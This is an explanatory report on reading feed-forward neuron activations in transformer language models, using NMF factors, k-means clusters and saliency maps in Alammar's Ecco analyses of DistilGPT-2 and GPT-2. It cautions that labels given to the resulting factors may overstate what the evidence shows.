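# Reading neuron activations in feed-forward layers, and the risk of giving factors human meanings they do not have

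## Feed-forward neurons, factors and names

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Most current ones are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words), represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Many papers call the feed-forward layer the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. These layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) noted in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*.

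Each feed-forward layer contains thousands of units called neurons. Software can record every neuron's output at every token, which gives researchers plenty of data for studying how a model arrives at its output. But the recordings don't include descriptions of what the neurons respond to. If forty neurons tend to fire together on certain words, a person or another language model has to look at the words and supply a description, or label, such as "weekdays". Labels make the recordings usable, but it is easy to claim more in a label than the evidence supports, a mistake called over-naming in this report.

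### From a token's vector to activations and back

Let h be the vector for one token as it arrives at the layer. The layer has two tables of learned weights, W_K and W_V. In the notation of Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, the calculation is:

MLP(h) = W_V σ(W_K h)

The table W_K holds one row of weights for each neuron. The layer multiplies each row by h, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives one number per neuron. It then applies a nonlinear function, σ, to each number separately. The result is the neuron's activation, written a_i for neuron i. The simplest choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives the usual convention that a neuron fires when its activation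 is positive.

The table W_V holds one column for each neuron. This column, v_i, is the neuron's output vector, and it has the same length as h. Multiplying W_V by the activations comes to the same thing as scaling each output vector by its neuron's activation and adding the results:

MLP(h) = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3 + … (one term for every neuron)

The model then adds this sum to h and passes on the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The formula omits constant bias terms, and many recent models multiply in an extra gate before the output step, but the output is still a sum of one contribution per neuron.

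An invented layer with three neurons shows the arithmetic. Take the phrase "see you Monday or Friday", and suppose that the vector at "Monday" is (1, 1, 1). To keep the example readable, let the three positions be the scores of three possible next words: "morning", "evening" and "afternoon". (The positions in a real model's vectors have no such ready meaning.)

| Neuron | Input weights | Weighted sum | Activation | Output vector | Contribution |
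|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, −1) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0, 0.8) | (2, 0, 1.6) |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 2, 1.4) | (0, 2, 1.4) |
| 3 | (−1, 0, −1) | −2 | 0 | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (2, 2, 3), and adding them to the original vector gives (3, 3, 4), so "afternoon" now has the highest value. The top word is "morning" for neuron 1 alone and "evening" for neuron 2 alone, so labelling each neuron by its top word would miss their combined effect. Neurons have compositional roles when they jointly produce something that none of them produces alone. Their roles would have been complementary if neuron 1 had worked only on numbers and neuron 2 only on commas.

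Real layers behave like this much of the time. Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 passages through a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In every layer, the word that the layer's output favoured most was not the top word of any single neuron for at least about 68% of the passages. They found these top words by comparing each vector with the model's output vocabulary, which assumes that all layers use the same coding as the last one. They called this assumption naive, and it is least safe in the lower layers. Single neurons can still be informative. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) treated each neuron's contribution as a small update to the model's prediction and found that many of these updates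 promote words that share a recognisable concept.

### The activation table and its factors

Recording the activations for a whole text gives a table with one row per neuron and one column per token. For the invented layer it might look like this:

| | see | you | Monday | or | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

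Neurons 1 and 2 always rise and fall together in a ratio of two to one, so two patterns are enough to rebuild the whole table. One consists of neuron 1 with weight 2 and neuron 2 with weight 1, and is present at strength 1 on "Monday" and strength 2 on "Friday". The other consists of neuron 3 alone and is present on "or". Each pattern is a factor, a weighted group of neurons that tends to fire together. A table from a real layer has thousands of rows and never splits into factors this cleanly, so researchers use an algorithm to find a few factors that rebuild it approximately. The study of DistilGPT-2, discussed next, uses one such algorithm.

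Each factor has an output vector, a direction in the residual stream equal to the weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors. When the first factor above appears at strength 1, it adds 2 × (1, 0, 0.8) + 1 × (0, 2, 1.4) = (2, 2, 3) to the residual stream. We can therefore compare a factor with both the words that trigger it and the words it promotes.

The table does not contain the factor's name. "Weekdays" fits the first factor, but so do "capitalised words", "words ending in -day" and "the days on which I will see you". We cannot choose between these descriptions from five tokens, and a longer text helps only if it contains words that fit some of them but not others, such as a capitalised name or the word "holiday".

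A saliency map, by contrast, scores each token of the input (or each pixel, in an image model) by how much it influenced one particular output. If a model continues "see you Monday or" with "Friday", a saliency map might give "Monday" a high score, but it would not show which neurons carried the influence. There are several formulas for the scores, one of which is given in the comparison of saliency maps with factors on repeated lists.

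### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The simplest way to name the parts of a layer would be to name one neuron at a time. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use "neuron" for any single output number in a network. They call a neuron that has learned one concept a focused neuron, and neurons that represent a concept in combination group neurons. Looking at activations by eye works tolerably for focused neurons and poorly for groups. Testing every group is also impractical, because a layer of 4,096 neurons contains more than 8 million pairs and 11 billion triples.

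Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, which requires that the neuron fire strongly for two distinct concepts and that changing its activation affect the model's behaviour on both. Under either definition, a one-word label for such a neuron will be wrong part of the time.

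The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. In one experiment, a network had to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the concepts were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

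The pentagon shows why this works and where it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap. If one concept is present at strength 1, measurements along the directions of the four absent concepts return 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. A ReLU removes the negative values. Subtracting a small amount first removes the 0.31 as well, but also shrinks the true value. If two concepts that are not neighbours appear together, each measures only 0.19, while the absent concept between them measures 0.62. The scheme is therefore useful only if concepts rarely occur together. If the two dimensions were two neurons, nearly every concept would affect both, and both would look polysemantic.

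The trade-off improves in larger spaces. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. But according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, recovering every combination of active concepts with a single linear map requires a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of active concepts.

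Superposition is a less certain explanation for the polysemantic neurons of large language models. Barez and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis and cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons arose even when there were enough neurons for every concept. Some neurons may also look polysemantic because the network's categories do not match human ones. In their course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) relay an example in which a small model may have one unit for text in capitals, while a large one has separate units for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A researcher with only the category "capitals" would describe all three of those units badly.

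Polysemantic neurons led many researchers to look for concepts in groups of neurons, or more generally in directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers in a vector. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained on a model's activations. One half turns an activation vector into strengths for a large set of learned directions, called features, and the other half rebuilds the vector from those strengths. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength of the features, so only a few features are active at a time, although the full set is usually several times larger than the vector. The features often have clearer triggers than neurons do, but Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of them stay the same when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

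Some recent work has returned to analysing neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). About 200 feed-forward neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference for the right verb almost completely, which put neurons on a par with sparse autoencoder features. They suggest that neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons because those used the layer's summed output instead of the activations themselves. Their result concerns how few neurons a task needs, and a neuron that matters for verb agreement may well fire for other reasons too. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

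The verb experiment relied on an intervention, which means deliberately changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output. Researchers may set an activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, as Arora and colleagues did with all the neurons outside their selected set. They may also raise it, or replace it with the same neuron's value on another input. Setting activations to zero is the simplest option, but it can put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, which makes a change in the output hard to interpret.

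### Three claims that a label can make

Suppose that someone labels a neuron "days of the week". The label could mean any of the following:

1. The neuron fires on these texts, and the texts mention days of the week.
2. The neuron fires on days of the week in general, and on nothing else.
3. The model uses the neuron when it deals with days of the week.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, that GPT-4, a later model, had given this exact label. The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about an evening music class. This supports claim 1, which requires only a list of the texts with the highest activations and an accurate description of what they share.

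Claim 2 covers texts that nobody has looked at yet. It fails if the neuron does not fire on something the label covers, or fires on something the label does not cover. This neuron did both. It did not fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. To test such a claim, Huang and colleagues list words and phrases that the label should cover, place them in new sentences, and separately search a large body of text for other things that make the neuron fire. Making the list requires judgment, because for a label such as "years between 2000 and 2003", someone has to decide whether 2000 and 2003 count.

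Firing is not enough to establish claim 3. A neuron may fire on every weekday while later layers ignore its output. The network then encodes the concept there without using it. Huang and colleagues test for use by swapping activations. Their example uses years, but the method also applies to weekdays. The model should complete the prompt "The day after Monday is" with "Tuesday". An experimenter then runs the prompt again, but replaces the neuron's activation with the value it had on "The day after Thursday is". If the neuron carries the identity of the day, the answer should change to "Friday". If the answer stays "Tuesday", the neuron does not carry that information by itself, although it may belong to a group that does, or other neurons may compensate for the change.

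The same claims arise for factors and sparse autoencoder features, and evidence for one claim does not settle the others. For example, amplifying a factor might change the model's answers about weekdays even though the factor also fires on Philadelphia. Shafran and colleagues therefore score each factor on both whether it separates sentences about the labelled concept from neutral ones and whether amplifying it steers the model's text towards that concept.

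Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar step from a statistical pattern to a name. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he summarised the pattern as a single factor, general intelligence or *g*. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reification, that is, of treating a mathematical summary of test scores as a real thing in the head. He stressed that the same scores can support different factors, and that Louis Thurstone had redrawn the axes to get several separate abilities instead of one dominant *g*. Defenders of factor analysis, including Arthur Jensen, replied that a factor does not have to be a thing to be useful, since *g* predicts school results and performance at work. Both points apply to neural networks. A factor can predict well where a group of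 neurons will fire, and another set of factors may rebuild the activation table equally well, which is why Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present the features of a sparse autoencoder as one workable decomposition and not as the true one. Unlike psychologists, who cannot set a pupil's *g* to a chosen value and repeat the exam, researchers can change a factor's strength inside a network and rerun the same text.

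## Grouping neurons while DistilGPT-2 counts

DistilGPT-2 is a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-2. It has six blocks, each with 3,072 feed-forward neurons, for a total of 18,432. Given the text "1, 2, 3", the model carries on counting. To do so, it has to alternate numbers with commas and make each number one higher than the last. In his 2020 article *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models*, Jay Alammar recorded the neurons' activations during this task and looked for groups that matched these two patterns. *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) describes the software behind the article, an open-source library that records a language model's activations and displays them interactively.

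Alammar argued that activations can reveal complementary and compositional roles when displayed well. Counting looked like a clear case of complementary roles, because the analysis produced one group of neurons for numbers and another for commas.

### Clusters of neurons in layer 4

Alammar began with layer 4, the fifth of six layers (numbering starts at 0). At this layer the correct next numbers rose to the top of the model's ranking of possible tokens. He plotted the activations with one row per neuron and one column per generated token. Most neurons were inactive at most steps, so most of the plot was blank, and he found it hard to interpret.

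Alammar then applied k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the rows. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, each a made-up row of activations. It assigns every neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The largest clusters were mostly inactive. One cluster fired most when the model produced a number, and another when it produced a comma. Another responded to numbers more weakly. One more fired on numbers, rarely on commas, and more strongly as the count went up.

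K-means compares neurons by distance, so it separates them by how strongly they fire as well as by when. For example, three neurons might have activations of (4, 0, 4, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) over four tokens. The first two fire on the same tokens but are 4.2 apart, while the second is only 1.4 from the third, which never fires. This may be why there was both a strong and a weak cluster for numbers. K-means also puts each neuron in exactly one cluster, so the neurons would look specialized even if most of them responded to both numbers and commas.

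The cluster that rises with the count is also hard to name, because the value of the number, its position in the text and the length of the list all increase together. "Tracks the size of the number" is only one of three descriptions that fit. A list that counts down, or one that starts at 50, would help separate them.

### Non-negative matrix factorization

Alammar's next method came from research on image models. Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, studied GoogLeNet, a network that classifies pictures. Each of its layers runs the same detectors at every position in the image, which produces too many activations for a person to look through. They arranged the activations in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each detector, and used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to split them into a few groups. A notebook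 for their software, Lucid, uses six groups for a picture of a dog and a cat, and five for a picture of flowers. Researchers still use the idea. Goodfire's *painting with concepts* applies NMF to the features of an image model to get larger units that people can edit, for example to make the grass in a picture taller.

For a language model, researchers start from an activation table like the one for "see you Monday or Friday". Call it A. NMF looks for two smaller tables, F and S, whose product is close to A:

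A ≈ F S, with no negative numbers in F or S

Each column of F is a factor and lists the weight of every neuron in it. The matching row of S gives the factor's strength at each token. (Papers on the method usually call the three tables V, W and H.) The algorithm tries to make the total squared error as small as possible:

error = sum over all neurons i and tokens t of (A_it − (F S)_it)²

Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave a simple way to do this. The algorithm fills F and S with positive starting numbers and then applies two updates in turn, where Fᵀ means F with its rows and columns swapped:

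S_jt ← S_jt × (FᵀA)_jt / (FᵀFS)_jt

F_ij ← F_ij × (ASᵀ)_ij / (FSSᵀ)_ij

In the first update, the numerator is the sum of the recorded activations at token t, each multiplied by its neuron's weight in factor j. The denominator is the same sum for the rebuilt activations. If the recorded total is larger than the rebuilt one, the ratio is above 1 and the factor's strength at that token goes up; if it is smaller, the strength goes down. The second update corrects the weights in the same way. Both updates multiply non-negative values by non-negative ratios, so the results stay non-negative without a separate step to enforce the constraint.

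A small invented table makes this concrete:

| | 4 | , | 5 | , |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

We start with a single factor and set every weight and strength to 1. At the token "4", the recorded total is 3 + 1 = 4 and the rebuilt total is 1 + 1 = 2, so the strength doubles to 2. The same happens at the other three tokens, so every cell in the rebuilt table is now 2. Each cell is off by 1, and the error is 8. Further updates change nothing, because no single factor can do better. A person who saw only this result would conclude that the two neurons fire equally on everything. With two factors, the error can fall to zero.

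Lee and Seung proved that the updates never increase the error. The updates guarantee only a local optimum, however, so a different starting point can lead to a different and possibly better answer.

Ecco's current code, shown in its *NMF* documentation, calls the NMF routine of scikit-learn, a general machine learning library, with one random start and at most 500 iterations. By default, scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.NMF* minimises the same squared error, but with a different algorithm, coordinate descent. The random start uses a fixed seed, so repeating an analysis on the same table gives the same factors. However, a single seed doesn't show how much the factors depend on the start. Running the analysis with twenty seeds and comparing the factors would test this with little computation.

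### Why NMF and not principal component analysis

Alammar first tried principal component analysis (PCA), an older and more common method. PCA subtracts each neuron's average, then looks for the patterns, called components, that account for most of the remaining variation. These components can include negative numbers. In the small table above, each neuron's average is 2, and one component reproduces all the remaining variation: weight 1 for neuron A, weight −1 for neuron B, and strengths of 1, −1, 1 and −1 at the four tokens. PCA therefore represents neuron B's high activation on commas as a negative weight times a negative strength. Alammar found such negative values hard to interpret and switched methods.

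With NMF, factors can only add to each other. PCA, in Lee and Seung's words, "uses cancellations to generate variability", so a component may contain large contributions that other components remove. NMF usually needs more factors than PCA for the same accuracy, as in the small table, where it needs two. Olah and colleagues accepted this because, in their experience, the NMF groups seemed more independent and meaningful, but they did not report a measurement. If researchers choose a method because its output is easier to name, that ease is not evidence that the names are right.

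NMF also requires nonnegative inputs. GoogLeNet's activations meet this requirement because it uses ReLU, but GPT-2 models use GELU, a smoother function that turns many negative inputs into small negative outputs, down to about −0.17. Ecco replaces these values with zero before it runs NMF, so the factors omit their contributions to the layer's output. One such value hardly matters, but a neuron at −0.1 subtracts a tenth of its output vector from the residual stream, and thousands of neurons may do so at once. Shafran and colleagues use semi-nonnegative factorization, a variant that accepts negative activations.

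### The number factor and the comma factor

For the main counting result, Alammar went beyond layer 4, took the neurons of all six layers and asked for two factors. One was strongest when the model produced numbers and the other when it produced commas. The number factor contained 5,449 neurons and the comma factor 8,542, with 4,365 neurons in both. The rest follows by subtraction:

| Neurons | Count | Share of all 18,432 |
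|---|---|---|
| In the number factor only | 1,084 | 5.9% |
| In the comma factor only | 4,177 | 22.7% |
| In both | 4,365 | 23.7% |
| In neither | 8,806 | 47.8% |

Of the 5,449 neurons in the number factor, 4,365 (80%) also belong to the comma factor. That is 1.7 times as many as the roughly 2,525 we would expect if membership in the two factors were independent. A neuron in one factor was therefore more likely than average to be in the other, which is the opposite of what we would expect if numbers and commas had separate sets of neurons.

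The overlap does not rule out a weaker kind of specialisation. If membership means any weight above zero, and the number factor is present only at number steps and the comma factor only at comma steps, then a neuron that fires at 4 on every number and at 0.01 on a single comma would count as shared. The 4,365 shared neurons could include many with a much larger weight in one factor than in the other, as well as neurons that fire equally on both and neurons that are active on almost any text and have no special connection with counting. Telling these apart would require comparing the sizes of each neuron's two weights, which the counts don't include. The evidence therefore supports two firing patterns that draw largely on the same neurons, in proportions that may differ, but does not show that separate sets of neurons handle numbers and commas.

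The names "number" and "comma" are also ambiguous, because a feed-forward layer processes the token that the model has just read, and its output helps to predict the next one. Ecco displays activations under the token being read if that token belongs to the prompt, but under the token being produced if the model generated it. In the generated text "4, 5, 6", the activations shown under "5" therefore come from the step at which the model read the comma before it. The same factor can be described as producing numbers or as responding to commas, and both descriptions fit any text in which numbers and commas strictly alternate. A list such as "apples, pears, plums" would distinguish the two descriptions, because it has commas with no numbers after them.

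### One table, several factorizations

NMF can also return different factors for the same table even when the fit is perfect. Write the small table as [3 1 3 1; 1 3 1 3], with a semicolon between rows. It has at least two exact factorizations:

[3 1 3 1; 1 3 1 3] = [3 1; 1 3] × [1 0 1 0; 0 1 0 1]

[3 1 3 1; 1 3 1 3] = [1 0; 0 1] × [3 1 3 1; 1 3 1 3]

In the first solution, one factor is present only on numbers and the other only on commas, and both neurons belong to both factors. We would call these a number factor and a comma factor with shared neurons. In the second, each factor is a single neuron and is present on every token, so we would describe two separate neurons that both respond to numbers and commas. The overlap between the factors is 100% in the first solution and zero in the second, although the activations are identical. There are infinitely many solutions in between. For example,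 factors with weights (5, 1) and (1, 5) reproduce the number columns at strengths 7/12 and 1/12, and the comma columns with the strengths swapped.

Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, explained the problem geometrically. Each column of the table can be seen as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The factors are the edges of a cone that must contain all the points, and the ban on negative numbers keeps the cone within the region where every coordinate is zero or more. If every activation is above zero, the points lie strictly inside that region, so the cone can widen or narrow a little and still contain them all. Each such cone gives another valid set of factors.

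They also proved that the answer is unique, apart from the order and scale of the factors, under three conditions. They had images in mind, made up of several parts that can each take several positions:

1. Each image really is a sum of non-negative parts.
2. Every part in every position has a pixel of its own, which is on when that part is in that position and off otherwise.
3. The images include every possible combination of positions.

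The test set consisted of 256 pictures of a stick figure with four limbs, one picture for each combination of four possible positions per limb. NMF correctly recovered the 16 limb positions. The figure also had a torso that never moved, which slightly violated the conditions, and faint copies of the torso appeared in several of the recovered limbs.

For a language model, tokens take the place of images and neurons take the place of pixels. Condition 2 then requires each factor to have a neuron that fires only for that factor. The small table fails this condition because both neurons fire on every token. If we add a neuron with activations (2, 0, 2, 0) and another with (0, 2, 0, 2), only the factorization with one number factor and one comma factor is possible, and the original two neurons belong to both factors.

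An exact factorization with only two factors is unique if each factor has a neuron with no weight in the other, and a token at which the other is absent. Otherwise, one can shift some weight from one factor to the other and adjust the strengths to compensate. Alammar's result appears to meet the first condition, with 1,084 neurons in the number factor only and 4,177 in the comma factor only. The second condition depends on the strengths at each token. His split may therefore be much better determined than the one in the small example. However, his factors rebuild the activations only approximately, and a different split might fit almost as well.

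Condition 3 is a bigger problem when there are more factors. In a count up from 1, 7 always follows 6 and always appears at the same position. Number and position never vary independently, so NMF cannot separate them. Neurons that fire on nearly every token are probably the counterpart of the torso. They would appear in several factors and could account for some of the overlap between the number and comma factors.

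### Names that depend on the number of factors

The user of NMF has to choose the number of factors. Ecco uses ten by default, and its documentation suggests 32 for DistilGPT-2. Users can't choose the number just by minimizing the reconstruction error, because the best achievable error never rises as factors are added. With as many factors as tokens, the most Ecco allows, each token can have its own factor and the error is zero.

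Alammar analysed the counting text with two factors and with five. Two factors can capture little more than the difference between numbers and commas, so their labels reflect that difference. Any further factors have to describe something else, such as differences among the numbers, differences among the commas, or the start of the text. For example, two factors would mostly obscure the rising activations found with k-means in layer 4. Whether DistilGPT-2 has "number neurons" or, say, "early-number neurons" and "late-number neurons" therefore depends partly on the number of factors chosen.

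Alammar's second example was a text in XML, a format that encloses pieces of text in tags. He used ten factors and matched them with elements of the format, such as line breaks, indentation, tag names and the text between tags. Another factor fired mainly on the first token, whatever it was. Two factors followed the bracket that closes a tag. The labels don't show whether the model distinguishes two kinds of closing bracket for which Alammar had no names, or whether ten factors were one too many and NMF split a single pattern in two.

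The third example was a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, for which he used only the neurons of layer 0. With ten factors, he found some that he associated with parts of speech, including pronouns, auxiliary verbs and linking verbs, and one for commas. With eighteen, factors for adverbs and word fragments appeared. With still more, some factors responded to individual words, such as "nothing" and "man". NMF fits all its factors again when we ask for more of them, unlike PCA, which keeps its existing components the same. The pronoun factor among eighteen may therefore contain different neurons from the pronoun factor among ten.

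Three of the ten Dostoevsky factors were active in particular parts of the passage (the beginning, the middle and the end). In the 2020 article, Alammar took this as a sign that some neurons track word order. He added that further work was needed to find out whether they respond directly to the position signal the model receives with each token or to something attention passes on. In the caption of the 2021 paper, he wrote without this reservation that the factors indicate "neurons that are sensitive to positional encodings". He also dropped a smaller reservation there, calling factor 5 the pronouns factor, although he wrote in the main text that it "seems to correlate with pronouns".

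The position factors might instead reflect content, because the beginning of a passage has its own words and subject. Alammar could have tested this by moving the opening sentences to the end and running the analysis again. Factors that track content would have moved with those sentences instead of staying at the beginning.

Another analysis in the same paper shows how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. Alammar trained simple classifiers to read a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Classifiers using the feed-forward activations of layer 0 were right 90.5% of the time. He then trained the same kind of classifier on randomly assigned tags, which it can learn only by memorising. This control scored about 81%, only 9.1 percentage points lower. In layer 10 the accuracy was slightly lower, at 88.8%, but the gap was 36.4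 points, which is much better evidence that the activations carry information about parts of speech. The pronoun factor had no comparable control, though Alammar advises readers to treat the paper's visualisations as a starting point for testable hypotheses.

### What one short text can tell us

Olah and colleagues warned that their groups described the network's behaviour on one particular image, and that each new image needed its own groups. The same applies to text. NMF finds the factors that best rebuild one table, so they reflect whatever varies most in that table. In a text of numbers and commas, this will be the difference between numbers and commas. It would be surprising if two factors had shown anything else, so the result is weaker evidence of how DistilGPT-2 organises its neurons than it seems.

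A better test would keep the neuron weights from the counting text and compute the factor's strength on new material, such as recipes, dates, prices and ordinary prose. If the number factor rose before numbers in all of these and stayed low elsewhere, that would support the label as a claim about numbers in general. It would still be a claim only about when neurons fire, because Alammar's number and comma factors came from activations alone. Olah and colleagues pointed out that researchers can factorize activations to show what the network detected, or factorize estimates of each neuron's effect on the output to show what caused the network's present behaviour. In their notebook, they estimated that two of the six groups in the dog and cat picture each raised the score for "Labrador retriever" by about 3.75 and slightly lowered the score for "tiger cat".

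A student project, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023), did intervene on neurons in the same model. The task was slightly different, in that the model had to continue sequences separated by spaces instead of commas, such as "147 148 149 150", which it did almost perfectly. Teplica removed the contribution of individual feed-forward neurons to find which mattered most, then looked at how the top 0.5% (about 90 neurons) responded to different numbers. About a third mainly followed the last digit, including a neuron in layer 1 that fired much more strongly on numbers ending in 1. Another third varied more slowly with the size of the number, often irregularly.

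The most important neurons were in layer 4, where Alammar had also started. A few of them mattered several times more than any neuron in another layer. One had activations that repeated every five numbers, and removing it alone lowered the probability of the correct next number by several percentage points.

A short text can be misleading about what these neurons respond to. One of Teplica's slowly varying neurons fired mostly on numbers below 30 and between 90 and 140. In a count that stops before 30, it would look like a neuron for numbers in general. In the same count, a neuron that fires mostly on numbers ending in 1 would fire on 1, 11 and 21, too few to establish a pattern. Both neurons might receive weight in the same factor, and labeling it "numbers" would hide the differences that help the model get from 20 to 21.

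Teplica's results also support looking at groups of neurons. Two neurons in layer 5 both responded most to numbers ending in 3 or 4, which suggests that the natural unit there is some combination of neurons. But it may be impossible to say which one. If a network represents a number by two waves, one shifted against the other, any mixture of the two is also a wave, and Teplica saw no reason to prefer one mixture over another. In that case the ambiguity would come from the network itself, and a better factorization algorithm would not remove it.

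## Reading repeated lists with saliency maps and with factors

Alammar also built saliency maps into Ecco, and he tried both saliency maps and factors on lists of numbers and commas. Each time the first token stood out. The two results look alike, but a factor needs more interpretation than a saliency map before we can use it to explain anything about the model.

### How gradient × input works

A saliency map explains one output token at a time. Ecco uses a formula called gradient × input, which gives input token i the score

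‖∇_{X_i} f_c(X_1, …, X_n) × X_i‖₂

Here X_i is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it before the first block, and f_c is the score that the model gives to the output token c. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the model on the text and take the score of the output token.
2. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient, which lists how fast that score would change if each number in the embedding increased slightly.
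3. Multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching number in the embedding. In a purely linear model, the product would be exactly what that number contributes to the score.
4. Square the products, add them up and take the square root. This is the L2 norm, written ‖ ‖₂, and it leaves one score per token.
5. Divide each token's score by the total for all tokens to get a percentage.

Step 4 involves a choice that affects the result. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers combine the products because one score per token gives a more intuitive overview. They can do this with a norm, as Ecco does, or with a plain sum. An invented example with two tokens shows the difference:

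| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Products | Sum | L2 norm | Share of norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, −2) | (2, −2) | 0 | 2.83 | 67% |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 33% |

The two products for token A cancel out, so in a linear model we could set its embedding to zero without changing the output score. Doing the same to token B would lower the score by 2. The norm still gives A twice the share of B. It also can't be negative, so a token that lowers the output score can get as large a share as one that raises it. Alammar chose the norm because Atanasova and colleagues (2020) found it performed better than other methods, although they tested it on text classification, not text generation.

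### Shakespeare's birth year

Alammar asked GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, what year William Shakespeare was born. The model correctly answered 1564, written as two tokens, "15" and "64". For the first token, his name received 53% of the importance, "year" 22%, "born" 14%, and the rest of the prompt 11%.

The map is easy to read because the tokens are familiar words and the important ones are those a person would pick. But the percentages only divide up the influence of the prompt, which does not contain the answer. The year comes from the model's weights, which the percentages leave out, so the map doesn't show where the model stores the date or how it retrieves it. "Year" might have scored well because it indicates that the answer is a number, or because it helps select this fact about Shakespeare from among others.

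A sensible-looking map can also be wrong about which text influenced the output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) separates plausibility (whether the selected text fits the answer) from faithfulness (whether it affected what the model wrote). Testing faithfulness requires changing the prompt, for example by removing the selected sentences. This test is limited because a model can often produce plausible text from memory without the relevant sentence.

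The second half of the year raises another problem. When the model writes "64", its input includes the "15" it has just produced. If the map gives "15" a high score, we still have to find out what led to "15". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through the generated tokens instead of scoring the prompt directly. To test this, the researchers deleted sentences in order of importance and measured how quickly the original answer became less probable. Their method did better in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average.

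### The first token of a list

Alammar also had GPT2-XL repeat "1," over and over, and the saliency map gave the first token the highest score. In the separate analysis of DistilGPT-2 counting, one factor fired only on the first token. Both results could mean that a model keeps the first item of a list as a reference to copy or count from, but this is only a guess.

However, first-token factors also appear in texts that are not lists of numbers, such as Alammar's XML example. These factors are active in the same place, but we would have to compare their neuron weights to know whether the same neurons are responsible. Still, a pattern that appears at the start of unrelated texts is poor evidence of how a model handles lists.

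Putting a sentence of ordinary prose before the list would be a simple test. The factor should then be active on the first number if it marks the start of a list, or on the first word of the prose if it marks the start of the text. The same test would work for the saliency map.

The repeated list also makes influence hard to measure. If the text contains twenty copies of "1", the model would probably still continue correctly after removing any one of them. A high score for the first copy doesn't mean that the model depends on it as an example. Changing the first "1" to "2" would test more directly whether the model copies it.

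### Attention sinks and massive activations

Later research offers an explanation unrelated to lists. In each attention part, several units called heads set how much information a token takes from itself and from earlier tokens. For each head, a token's attention weights must add up to 100%. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured these weights in 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In every layer except the bottom two, more than half of the last token's attention often went to the first token. Researchers call a token that attracts attention in this way an attention sink.

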